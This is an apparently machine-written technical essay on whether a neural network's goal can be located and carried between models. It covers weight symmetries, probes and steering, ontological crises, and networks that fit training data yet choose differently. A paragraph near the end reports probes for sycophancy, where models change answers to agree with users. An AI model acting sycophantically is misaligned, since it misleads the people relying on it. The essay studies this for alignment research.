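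Steering doesn't automatically expose the mistake. Any probe whose weights on the two red units add up to 1 reads redness perfectly. If the probe uses only the unit with outgoing weight 5, adding its direction to the activity raises the score by 5, which suggests a goal of seeking red things. If it uses only the other unit, adding its direction lowers the score by 5, which suggests a goal of avoiding them. If it uses both equally, adding its direction has no effect on the score. Only this last direction moves the activity in a way that a change of input could, because every input gives the two red units the same activity.

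The red units could start to matter if training resumed. If a small step of gradient descent raises the score of a red door, the network's overall weight on redness rises 26 times as much as its weight on doors. This is because each red unit's large outgoing weight magnifies the change in its incoming weight. The two outgoing weights have opposite signs, so the incoming weights move in opposite directions and their effects add up. A copy without the red units has no weight on redness to raise, so the two networks could have different goals after the same further training.

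### Reading a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard think their classifiers, both linear and non-linear, failed to identify a network's task from its raw weights because the weights contain no goal to find. They appeal to multiple realisability, the idea that systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways, which would leave a classifier no common trace to learn. Their networks, which they describe as linear feed-forward networks, each learned to separate the points of one of two synthetic datasets. Each dataset had two bell-shaped clusters that a straight boundary could separate.

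Symmetry can explain this only if the networks had a hidden layer, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't report their depth or width. Suppose they had one, and consider a single hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, which outputs awx for input x. Say one task requires aw = 6 and the other aw = −6. Networks trained on the first task could then have weights (w, a) of (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and those trained on the second could have (2, −3) or (−2, 3). These four points form an XOR pattern, so no linear classifier can separate the tasks, even though the product of the weights identifies each one. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply the weights, but with many hidden units it would have to learn from at most 1,000 examples which weights to multiply and which products to add.

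Without a hidden layer, there are no units to swap, flip or rescale. Each weight multiplies one input feature, so networks trained on the same two clusters should end up with similar weights. A classifier should then succeed, unless the two tasks happened to need similar boundaries or the clusters varied from one network to the next. A failure for either of those reasons would result from the design of the test.

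Multiple realisability in a stronger sense, where networks reach the same answers through different algorithms, hardly applies here, because a linear network of any depth computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant if it has biases. A simple control would be to multiply each network's weight matrices together and give the classifier the product. Success would suggest that symmetry was the obstacle, whereas the tasks or the classifier would be the more likely problem if it failed.

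### Many explanations of one network

A network can also have multiple explanations when its weights are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units, and then searched for every explanation of how it worked. Each explanation paired an algorithm made of logic gates with a mapping from the activity of particular units to the values of those gates.

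One search began with circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other search began with two algorithms, one combining "A or B" with "not both" and the other combining "A without B" with "B without A". To test whether certain units carried a step of an algorithm, the researchers ran the network on one input, replaced those units' activity with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 mappings from steps to units that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

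As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

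These results cast more doubt on claims about where and how a network computes something than on claims about what it computes. Under every explanation, the network computes XOR. Much of the difference between circuits may also come from the narrow range of test inputs, which were zeros and ones with some noise. Removing part of a network usually changes its function, but a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers on the XOR data. Requiring each circuit to match the full network's output on all inputs would probably eliminate many of the 85. So the results partly reflect different functions that have the same outputs on a limited set of inputs.

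Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network. This is less reassuring for locating the part of a network that carries its goal, because two explanations that both pass the tests can point to different parts.

### Narrowing the choice

Causal interventions can rule out some bad explanations, since a unit that correlates with a goal may have no effect, but all 159 mappings had already passed a causal test. An intervention can also create activity that no input produces, as steering one red unit does. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and allowed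 people to manipulate it. This is a good defence of using an explanation to control a model, but a weaker defence of using it to identify a goal. Painting the door blue is a better test of the goal than steering one red unit, because the response to steering doesn't show which objects the network picks when nobody interferes.

Another reply is to agree on a standard version of each network. For a given number of hidden units, this could be the weight setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that these symmetries connect. This choice removes cancelling units, which add to the sum without affecting the network's output. It also balances the weights on either side of each ReLU unit, since two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal in size.

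The original scoring network has a sum of 1² + 2² + 1² + 1² = 7, and the swapped and rescaled copy has about 14.1. The minimum is 6, with weights of √2 on both sides of the x₁ unit and 1 on both sides of the x₂ unit. The similarity between two options is then

$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = 2x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$$

when the features are positive. The feature that counts twice as much in the score now counts twice as much in the geometry, so the geometry does reflect what the network ranks highly.

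Theiss and colleagues prove that this rule gives a ReLU network a unique geometry under two conditions. First, the essential units must be able to produce the function without extra units to supply a leftover linear or constant part. Second, if a unit's contribution is defined as its incoming weights and bias multiplied by its outgoing weight, the essential units' contributions must be linearly independent. All six XOR types meet these conditions if we ignore the constant added to the output.

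A tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 0 and falls back to 0 at 1, fails the second condition. Its three units can all switch on towards the right or all towards the left. Both versions have the same minimal sum of squares but different geometries. Networks with six or more hidden units can have any mixture of the two.

The result also depends on the rule. Penalising the size of the hidden activity instead of the incoming weights can produce a different geometry, and sometimes no minimum exists. Training may not end at a minimum either, so a researcher would have to convert each network to its standard version before comparing it with others.

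Measuring only what affects the output avoids much of this. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, a researcher can total the units that share a crease by multiplying the length of each unit's incoming weight vector (including the bias) by its outgoing weight and adding the results. Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries in their catalogue connect two such networks exactly when the networks have the same totals and the same leftover linear part. In every version of the scoring network, the totals are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In the maze network, the total for redness is 5 − 5 = 0, no matter how well a probe can read redness. Deeper networks have no such simple sum, because a unit's effect depends on all the layers after it.

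The effect on the output also has to be zero for every possible input before anyone can dismiss a unit. Suppose one of the maze network's red units read d instead of r:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + 5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(r) - 5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(d).$$

In mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, r always equals d, so the last two terms cancel. A researcher who tested only those mazes could delete both units without noticing any difference. But a blue door scores −4 and a red object that isn't a door scores 5, so this network goes to the red object.

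## Carrying a goal from one network to another

Every rewriting so far changed a network's hidden units together with the weights applied to them, so the goal stayed attached to whatever represented it. But a goal specified in terms of one model of the world may not carry over to another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal refers to things the new model may not contain.

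The programmers could define the goal over sensor readings instead, since these don't depend on the model. De Blanc objects that the programmers care about changes in the world, and that an agent built to maximise a signal may manipulate the signal. He looks for a systematic way to translate the goal.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the new state produces a sensor reading. The matrix Tᵃ holds the transition probabilities for action a, and the matrix S holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

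A matching φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it matches. A second matching, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. To test the pair, one predicts the new model's behaviour by a detour: translate a new state into old ones, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to make such predictions as accurate as possible in both directions, by minimising

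$$\sum_a \big[D(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \varphi) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \varphi T_1^a \psi)\big] + D(S_1 \,\|\, S_0\varphi) + D(S_0 \,\|\, S_1\psi).$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that come from another, and is zero only if the two are equal. Here it is summed over the columns of the matrices. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula don't fit together.)

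De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, and its sensors distinguish the left end, the right end and everything between. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and it stopped at several different local optima. The best one matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

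De Blanc also requires that the names of the states make no difference, and that φ be an isomorphism whenever the two models have the same structure. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves every transition and every reading. But two models can have more than one isomorphism between them.

### Two rooms that mirror each other

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms that look exactly alike, with a door between them. It can stay or cross. Its old model calls the rooms Left and Right, and its goal gives Left a utility of 1 and Right a utility of 0. Its new model calls the same two rooms 1 and 2, where 1 is in fact the left room. In both models,

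$$T^{\text{stay}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{\text{cross}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The straight matching pairs room 1 with Left and room 2 with Right, and the crossed matching does the reverse. Both preserve every prediction, since staying keeps the agent in the same room, crossing takes it to the other room, and the two rooms look the same. De Blanc's total divergence is therefore zero for each. But the crossed matching gives room 1 a utility of 0 and room 2 a utility of 1, so a goal that valued the left room now values the right room.

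The straight and crossed matchings are the only perfect ones. A compromise that splits each room evenly between Left and Right would give both rooms equal value, but it can't predict where the agent will be after staying or crossing, and its total divergence is 8 ln 2, or about 5.5.

Swapping the rooms is an automorphism, a relabelling of a structure's parts that leaves the structure unchanged. Combining a perfect matching with an automorphism always gives another perfect matching. In a ring of four identical rooms where the agent can stay or go clockwise, the four rotations are the automorphisms, so "value this room" has four possible translations. A goal that doesn't depend on which room is which, such as being wherever the light is on, has the same translation under every perfect matching.

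One recorded choice is enough to settle the two-room case. Suppose the agent was in the left room just before the change of model and chose to stay, and the new model correctly places that moment in room 1. The agent would still stay under the straight matching but would change rooms under the crossed matching, so anyone who requires the same choice at the same moment can reject the crossed matching. The choice has to come from an actual moment, because comparing choices room by room through the matching itself would not distinguish the two matchings. The crossed matching pairs room 1 with Right, where the old agent would also have changed rooms.

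An observation can also break the mirror symmetry between the rooms. If a lamp is visible only in the left room, the crossed matching predicts the wrong reading in both rooms and its divergence becomes infinite. Smaller differences between the rooms help less. If a sensor reads "warm" 60% of the time in the left room and 40% in the right, the crossed matching has a divergence of 0.32. At 51% and 49%, the divergence is only 0.003, which a small error in the new model could easily outweigh. De Blanc's corridor avoids the problem in two ways, since its ends look different and moving left and moving right are separate actions.

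Rewriting a single network doesn't create this ambiguity. When the scoring network's two hidden units swapped places, their outgoing weights moved with them. If those weights had stayed in place, (1, 2) would have scored 5 and (0, 3) would have scored 6, reversing the network's choice. The crossed matching is also harmless if the agent's belief about its location crosses over with its goal. The agent would then think it was in room 2, value room 2, and stay. So an exact symmetry can produce rival goals only when someone separates a goal from the model it refers to and has to rejoin them.

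### When two trained networks must correspond

Moving a goal direction between two separately trained networks requires exactly this kind of joining, and nobody has a record of how their units correspond. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under some conditions a simple correspondence must exist in the last layer. Their theorem covers networks that give an output y the probability

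$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h(x))}{\sum_{z}\exp(w_z\cdot h(x))},$$

where h(x) is the final-layer activity, a list of M numbers, and w_y is a learned vector for the output y. Most language models have this form, with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and so do ordinary image classifiers.

Suppose a second network, with activity h′ and vectors w′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs y and z is also the same in both, and taking logarithms gives

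$$(w_y-w_z)\cdot h(x) = (w'_y-w'_z)\cdot h'(x).$$

Each pair of outputs supplies one such equation. Take M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, and make these vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The equations combine into Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), so

$$h'(x)=A\,h(x),\qquad A=L'^{-\mathsf T}L^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix A is the same for every input. The proof needs M independent differences between outputs, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

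The differences between output vectors change by the inverse transpose of A, the same rule that applies to probes from the scoring network. So if two networks have equal outputs, a goal that can be read linearly from the last layer of one can also be read linearly from the last layer of the other. But if the outputs are equal only on the training distribution, the proof relates their last-layer activities only on those inputs. The proof also doesn't cover earlier layers, where two networks that compute the same function may not correspond at all, as the capped-addition example showed.

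Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' activations were more linearly related in the last layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the models have different widths and don't give identical probabilities.

### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated activity

Separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two networks' outputs can be nearly equal, as measured by KL divergence, without their activity being nearly related.

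Their construction can be illustrated with six labels spaced evenly around a circle. Each label's output vector has length ρ, and the first network's activity for each picture points close to the direction of that picture's label. The second network swaps the positions of "dog" and "truck", along with the activity for pictures of dogs and trucks, and leaves the other four labels in place. A linear map of the plane that keeps those four in place keeps every point in place, so no linear map relates the two networks' activities.

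The KL divergence between the two networks approaches zero as the length ρ of the output vectors grows, even though the activity doesn't change. If a picture's activity has length 1 and points straight at its own label, a neighbouring label 60 degrees away is less likely by a factor of exp(ρ/2). At ρ = 18, the neighbouring label's probability is about 0.0001, and both networks put nearly all the probability on the same label.

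Nielsen and colleagues simulated networks built on this principle. They measured linear similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of activities exactly and 0 if they have no linear relation. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never exceeded 0.001. It follows that two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated activity.

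The two networks differ mainly in the probabilities of answers they almost never give. For example, "dog" may be next to "cat" in the first network, while "truck" is next to "cat" in the second. If we remove "cat" from the allowed answers, the first network may choose "dog" for a cat picture and the second may choose "truck". This matters when a goal is a ranking, because two networks can agree almost perfectly on the best option and still rank the others differently.

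Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does guarantee similar activity when it is small. It compares log-probabilities, so the difference between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million counts. For each label, they scale the log-probabilities by how much these vary from input to input, relative to a reference label, and then measure how much the gap between the two networks varies. They repeat this with the roles of labels and inputs exchanged. The distance is the largest of these values, apart from two lightly weighted terms that make it a metric. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the activities, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε after a linear change of coordinates.

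This guarantee is weak for large networks. It rules something out only if ε is below 0.25 with two dimensions, or below 0.0005 with a thousand. In the simulated pairs, the distance stayed at about 1.32 however small the KL divergence became.

Training can produce similar rearrangements. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Their last layer was also much narrower than those used in practice. On an artificial task, wider networks were closer together under the new distance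 and had more similar activity.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) examined whether "student" networks trained to imitate a "teacher" keep the concepts that a probe can read in it. The teacher classified pictures of birds and also represented attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher matched or beat its accuracy on the bird classes, but linear classifiers fitted to their activity identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance (1 in 33). Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, preserved the attributes much better. These students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from imitating it more closely overall.

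If no output's probability is too low, a small KL divergence limits the difference in logits, but only loosely. When every probability is at least one in a million, the paper's bound on the squared logit distance is about 760 million times the KL divergence.

### Moving probes and steering directions in practice

These theorems don't settle what happens between the language models people train in practice. To find out, researchers run the same sentences through two models and fit a matrix that maps the activity of one to the activity of the other. Using the same sentences removes most of the mirror problem, because each sentence pairs a particular state of one model with a particular state of the other. De Blanc's procedure compares only the structure of the two models, without such pairs.

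How well a direction carries over from one model to another depends heavily on how words are paired when fitting the map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce a word, and did this for thousands of words. For each of 56 pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding a rotated direction halfway through the receiving model changed the scores of 2,499 other words, and these changes correlated at 0.78 with those caused by the model's own direction. With an unrestricted linear map, the correlation was 0.85. The correlation disappeared when they shuffled the word pairs before fitting.

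These directions concern single words, which every language model has to predict. Broader concepts have transferred less evenly, even between models of the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million, where they were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. They also transferred steering directions that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language, which worked almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others.

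Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions carry over between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved steering directions with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, as the transport rule requires. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could account for some of the loss.

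Even within one model, the best probe for truthfulness was a poor steering direction. Steering with it shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Successfully carrying a probe to another model therefore doesn't show that the second model uses that direction to choose.

Other tests of steering are less encouraging. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models, in which carried directions had a win rate of 71.0%, the receiving models' own directions 68.0% and the baseline 65.7%. The advantage of carried directions wasn't statistically significant, and the models' own directions added only 2.3 points, which left little effect to transfer. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) moved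 whole activations between Pythia models rather than single directions. Adding them gave no reliable improvement on questions that take several steps, and replacing the receiving model's own activations with them made its answers much worse. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied directions for ten traits, such as a liking for an animal. Steering a model with its own direction for a trait helped it predict text it had generated under that trait, but helped less with another model's text. This suggests part of each direction is specific to its model.

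The most useful comparison for locating goals is between properties of the input and properties of the model's own behaviour. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations on 600 neutral sentences for 30 ordered pairs among six models. Probes for properties of a prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance performance. Sycophancy probes had to predict whether the receiving model would change its answer to agree with the user. The chance that they ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another.

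Part of this drop occurred because the models gave in to the user on different prompts, not because the map failed. For the second kind of probe, this disagreement accounted for 31% of the drop across all 300 prompts, and for 98% on a narrower set that the models shared. A goal is more like sycophancy than like the safety of a prompt, because it depends on what the network does with the information. Two models may both represent whether the user is wrong, while only one tends to agree anyway.

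Alpman and Altun also found that more flexible maps reproduced the activity on neutral text better than rotations did but carried probes less well, because the flexible maps shrank some directions much more than others. A close fit to the fitting data is therefore weak evidence that a map will carry a goal correctly. In the mazes where every door is red, for example, a map could match one network's door unit perfectly to another network's redness unit, which would turn a probe for doors into a probe for redness.

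## Two networks that agree on the training data and choose differently elsewhere

The same confusion between two features can arise when a network learns its goal, and the two-feature scoring network is small enough to work this out exactly. Suppose a programmer trains it only on options whose features are equal, such as (1, 1) and (1.4, 1.4), and the correct score is three times the shared value. To keep the algebra short, the incoming weights stay at 1 and training adjusts only the outgoing weights, a and b, which can't be negative. When both features equal t, the network's score is

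$$a\cdot t + b\cdot t = (a+b)\,t,$$

so any pair of weights that adds up to 3 gives the correct score for every training option.

The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both fit the training data. Given a choice between the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), a network with weights (2, 1) scores them 2 and 1 and picks (1, 0), while a network with weights (1, 2) scores them 1 and 2 and picks (0, 1). The training data can't distinguish between these two opposed goals. The weights (3, 0) also fit, and they make x₂ irrelevant. If negative weights were allowed, (4, −1) would fit too, and x₂ would count against an option.

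No exact symmetry turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). Swapping or rescaling units preserves the product of incoming and outgoing weights for each feature, and for x₁ this product is 2 in one network and 1 in the other. Exchanging the outgoing weights while leaving the incoming weights in place turns one network into the other, but changes the score of (1, 0) from 2 to 1. This exchange preserves the score only where x₁ = x₂, so it is a data-dependent symmetry.

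### Why more of the same data helps slowly

Real features are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the average of the two features, t, ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The two networks' scores then differ by

$$(2x_1+x_2)-(x_1+2x_2)=x_1-x_2,$$

so their mean squared disagreement in training is 0.01² = 0.0001. On the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores differ by 1, which makes the squared disagreement 10,000 times as large. Looking at choices instead of scores doesn't help much. Between two random training options, the networks choose differently only about 0.4% of the time, and only when the options are nearly tied.

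Suppose the correct scores come from the weights (2, 1), but each training label has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we write the outgoing weights as 1.5 + c and 1.5 − c, the score becomes 3t + c(x₁ − x₂). One network has c = 0.5 and the other has c = −0.5. Only the small difference between the features carries any information about c, so the standard error of an estimate from n examples is

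$$\frac{0.1}{0.01\sqrt{n}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 examples, the standard error is 1, as large as the gap between the two networks. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 examples, but a single labelled example of the option (1, 0) would also tell the networks apart.

With perfect labels, one example with unequal features is enough to determine c, but gradient descent converges to it slowly. The outputs are about 200 times as sensitive to the sum of the two weights as to their difference. With a step size that corrects the sum in one step, gradient descent needs about 30,000 steps to move the weights from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), where the network is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The programmer may well stop before then, since the loss is only 0.0001 at the start. The starting weights and the course of training therefore affect which of the two networks the result is closer to, as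 do the data.

### What exact agreement would settle

If two networks agree exactly over a whole region of inputs, it could be much easier to rule out that they choose differently elsewhere, depending on their activation functions. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Tanh and GELU are analytic, and so is any network that combines them through sums, products and compositions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers with such activation functions are analytic in both their weights and their input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words.

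Suppose two analytic networks, f and g, agree exactly on an open region, one containing a small ball around each of its points. Their difference d = f − g is zero throughout the region, and so are all of d's derivatives. By continuity, the derivatives are also zero at any point on the region's edge. Up to constant factors, these derivatives are the coefficients of d's power series at that point, so d is also zero a little way past the edge. The region where d is zero therefore can't have an edge, so it covers the whole input space.

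If two tanh networks give exactly the same outputs for every small alteration of one photograph, they give the same outputs for every picture.

The data in the example don't qualify because they lie on a line, which contains no open region of the plane. The tanh versions of the two scorers, 2·tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) and tanh(x₁) + 2·tanh(x₂), agree everywhere on the line x₁ = x₂ and nowhere else.

The argument also requires equal scores, but an observer may see only choices. Networks with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both score any option close to (5, 5) above any option close to (1, 1). These pairs of options fill an open region, yet the two networks choose differently between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Picking the higher score involves a sudden switch that no power series can describe, so agreement on choices in one region doesn't extend to others the way agreement on scores does.

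### Units that stay silent on the data

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it isn't analytic, and two ReLU networks can agree exactly on an open region and differ outside it. For example, we can add a third unit to the original scoring network:

$$s = 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.5).$$

The new unit outputs zero unless x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.5, which is 50 standard deviations of the training noise. On the training data, the network's scores exactly match the original's. But the option (1, 0) now scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the network picks (0, 1) instead. No realistic amount of the same kind of data would reveal the unit. Gradient descent wouldn't remove it either, because the unit's weights get zero gradient when it outputs zero. Only something like weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, would change it.

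Other silent units are harmless because no input can activate them. Grigsby and colleagues describe such units in deeper layers. If h₁ and h₂ are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, and so never negative, ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) is always zero, and changing the unit's outgoing weight is an exact symmetry. Someone who records only the activity on the training data can't distinguish such a unit from one that an unusual input would activate. In simple cases, they can tell the two apart by examining the weights. For instance, if the inputs can take any value, some input will activate any first-layer unit with a non-zero incoming weight.

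Grillo and Montúfar's theorem on recovering ReLU weights uses the network's outputs on every possible input. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, need the outputs only on a subset of inputs. They prove that if two networks agree exactly on that subset, and both meet certain conditions, their weights are the same up to swaps and rescalings, so the networks also agree on all other inputs.

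Each layer must have the same number of units in both networks. The rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix must be linearly independent, which rules out any layer with more units than the one before it. Every unit's crease, where the unit switches on or off, must pass through the region that the data cover, and the rest of the network must respond to the unit there. The creases from later layers must not line up into a complete straight line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) across that region, because they could then be mistaken for a crease from the first layer. Under these conditions, one can identify the first layer from its straight creases, remove it and repeat this for the next layer.

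The original scoring network meets the conditions if both features range from −1 to 1, because its creases at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 cross that square. It doesn't meet them on the training options, whose features are all well above zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a simpler case, the network ReLU(x + a) − a. For every positive a, this network outputs x on all inputs of 1 or more. But at x = −3, it outputs −1 if a = 1 and −3 if a = 5.

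Each condition has a counterexample, and this is the only one in which the two networks compute different functions. In the others, the networks give the same output on every input, even though swapping and rescaling neurons can't turn one set of weights into the other. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) equals ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a. Those cases make it harder to locate a goal in the weights but no harder to say what the goal is. When a crease lies outside the training data, as it does here, the data may not determine what the goal is.

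The requirement on layer sizes already excludes many networks. For instance, the feedforward layers in a transformer are usually several times as wide as their input.

### Approximate agreement, finite samples and text

Training makes networks agree only approximately, and a unit in an analytic network can be almost as hard to detect on the training data as one in a ReLU network. For example, a unit that contributes 1 + tanh(10(x − 2)) to the output adds less than 0.000000005 for x below 1 but almost 2 for x above 3. The analytic argument requires only that the contribution isn't exactly zero throughout the region.

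In practice it can be exactly zero, because computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(−10) rounds to −1, so a computer would get exactly zero for this unit on every input below 1. Two networks with analytic activation functions can therefore produce identical outputs over a whole region and differ by almost 2 outside it. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation (storing numbers at low precision) can likewise break their own theorem.

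The ReLU theorem doesn't extend easily to approximate agreement either. It reasons from equal outputs to equivalent weights, and from there to equal behaviour elsewhere. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier proof that nearly equal outputs don't imply nearly equal weights, even when the outputs are close on every input. For example,

$$1000\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1000\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.000001)$$

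never exceeds 0.001, so its output is close to that of a network whose weights are all zero. Someone who knows only that two networks nearly agree on the data can't use their weights to infer that they nearly agree elsewhere.

Training sets are also finite, so they contain no open region. Suppose a network is correct at x = 1, 2 and 3. Adding a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to its function leaves those three values unchanged and can change the value at x = 4 to any number. The new function is still analytic if the old one was, because the added term is a polynomial.

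In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) ask whether a network's weights can be changed slightly, other than by rescaling, without changing any output on a finite sample. One can test this by computing the ranks of certain matrices. A network fails the test if one of its units is inactive on the whole sample, because small changes to that unit's weights have no effect there. A researcher could therefore use the test as a warning about the hidden unit in the three-unit scorer.

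Passing the test is less reassuring, because it rules out only rivals that have nearby weights and agree exactly on the training data. If only its two outgoing weights can vary, the two-unit scorer passes when at least one training option has unequal features, even if they differ by a millionth. With a difference that small, it would be impossible in practice to distinguish the weights (2, 1) from (1, 2).

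Text inputs are even further from meeting the conditions of these theorems. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes that a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and each is an isolated point in the embedding space. Two language models could agree on all but one of these prompts, and the analytic argument would still not establish whether they agree on the last one.

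Nikolaou and colleagues apply the analytic argument to the weights, which do vary continuously. They prove that, for almost all weight settings, any two different prompts produce different internal activity at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six language models. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because a model that keeps every prompt distinct has the information it would need to treat an unfamiliar prompt differently from all the familiar ones.

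For language models, Reizinger and colleagues point out that a perfect fit would in principle determine the model's behaviour on every prompt, if every possible sequence has some probability in the training distribution. But KL divergence, the usual measure of fit, weights each prompt by how often it occurs. If a prompt occurs once in a billion texts, and a model's continuations diverge from the correct distribution by 10 on that measure, the total rises by only 0.00000001. No training run would get close enough to a perfect fit for that difference to be detectable.

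### Changing a network while protecting chosen inputs

The rival scorers rely on an unusually simple dataset. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for making rivals of a much broader class of networks. The method changes one hidden unit, then adjusts the outgoing weights of a few other units so that the total output stays the same on a chosen set of inputs.

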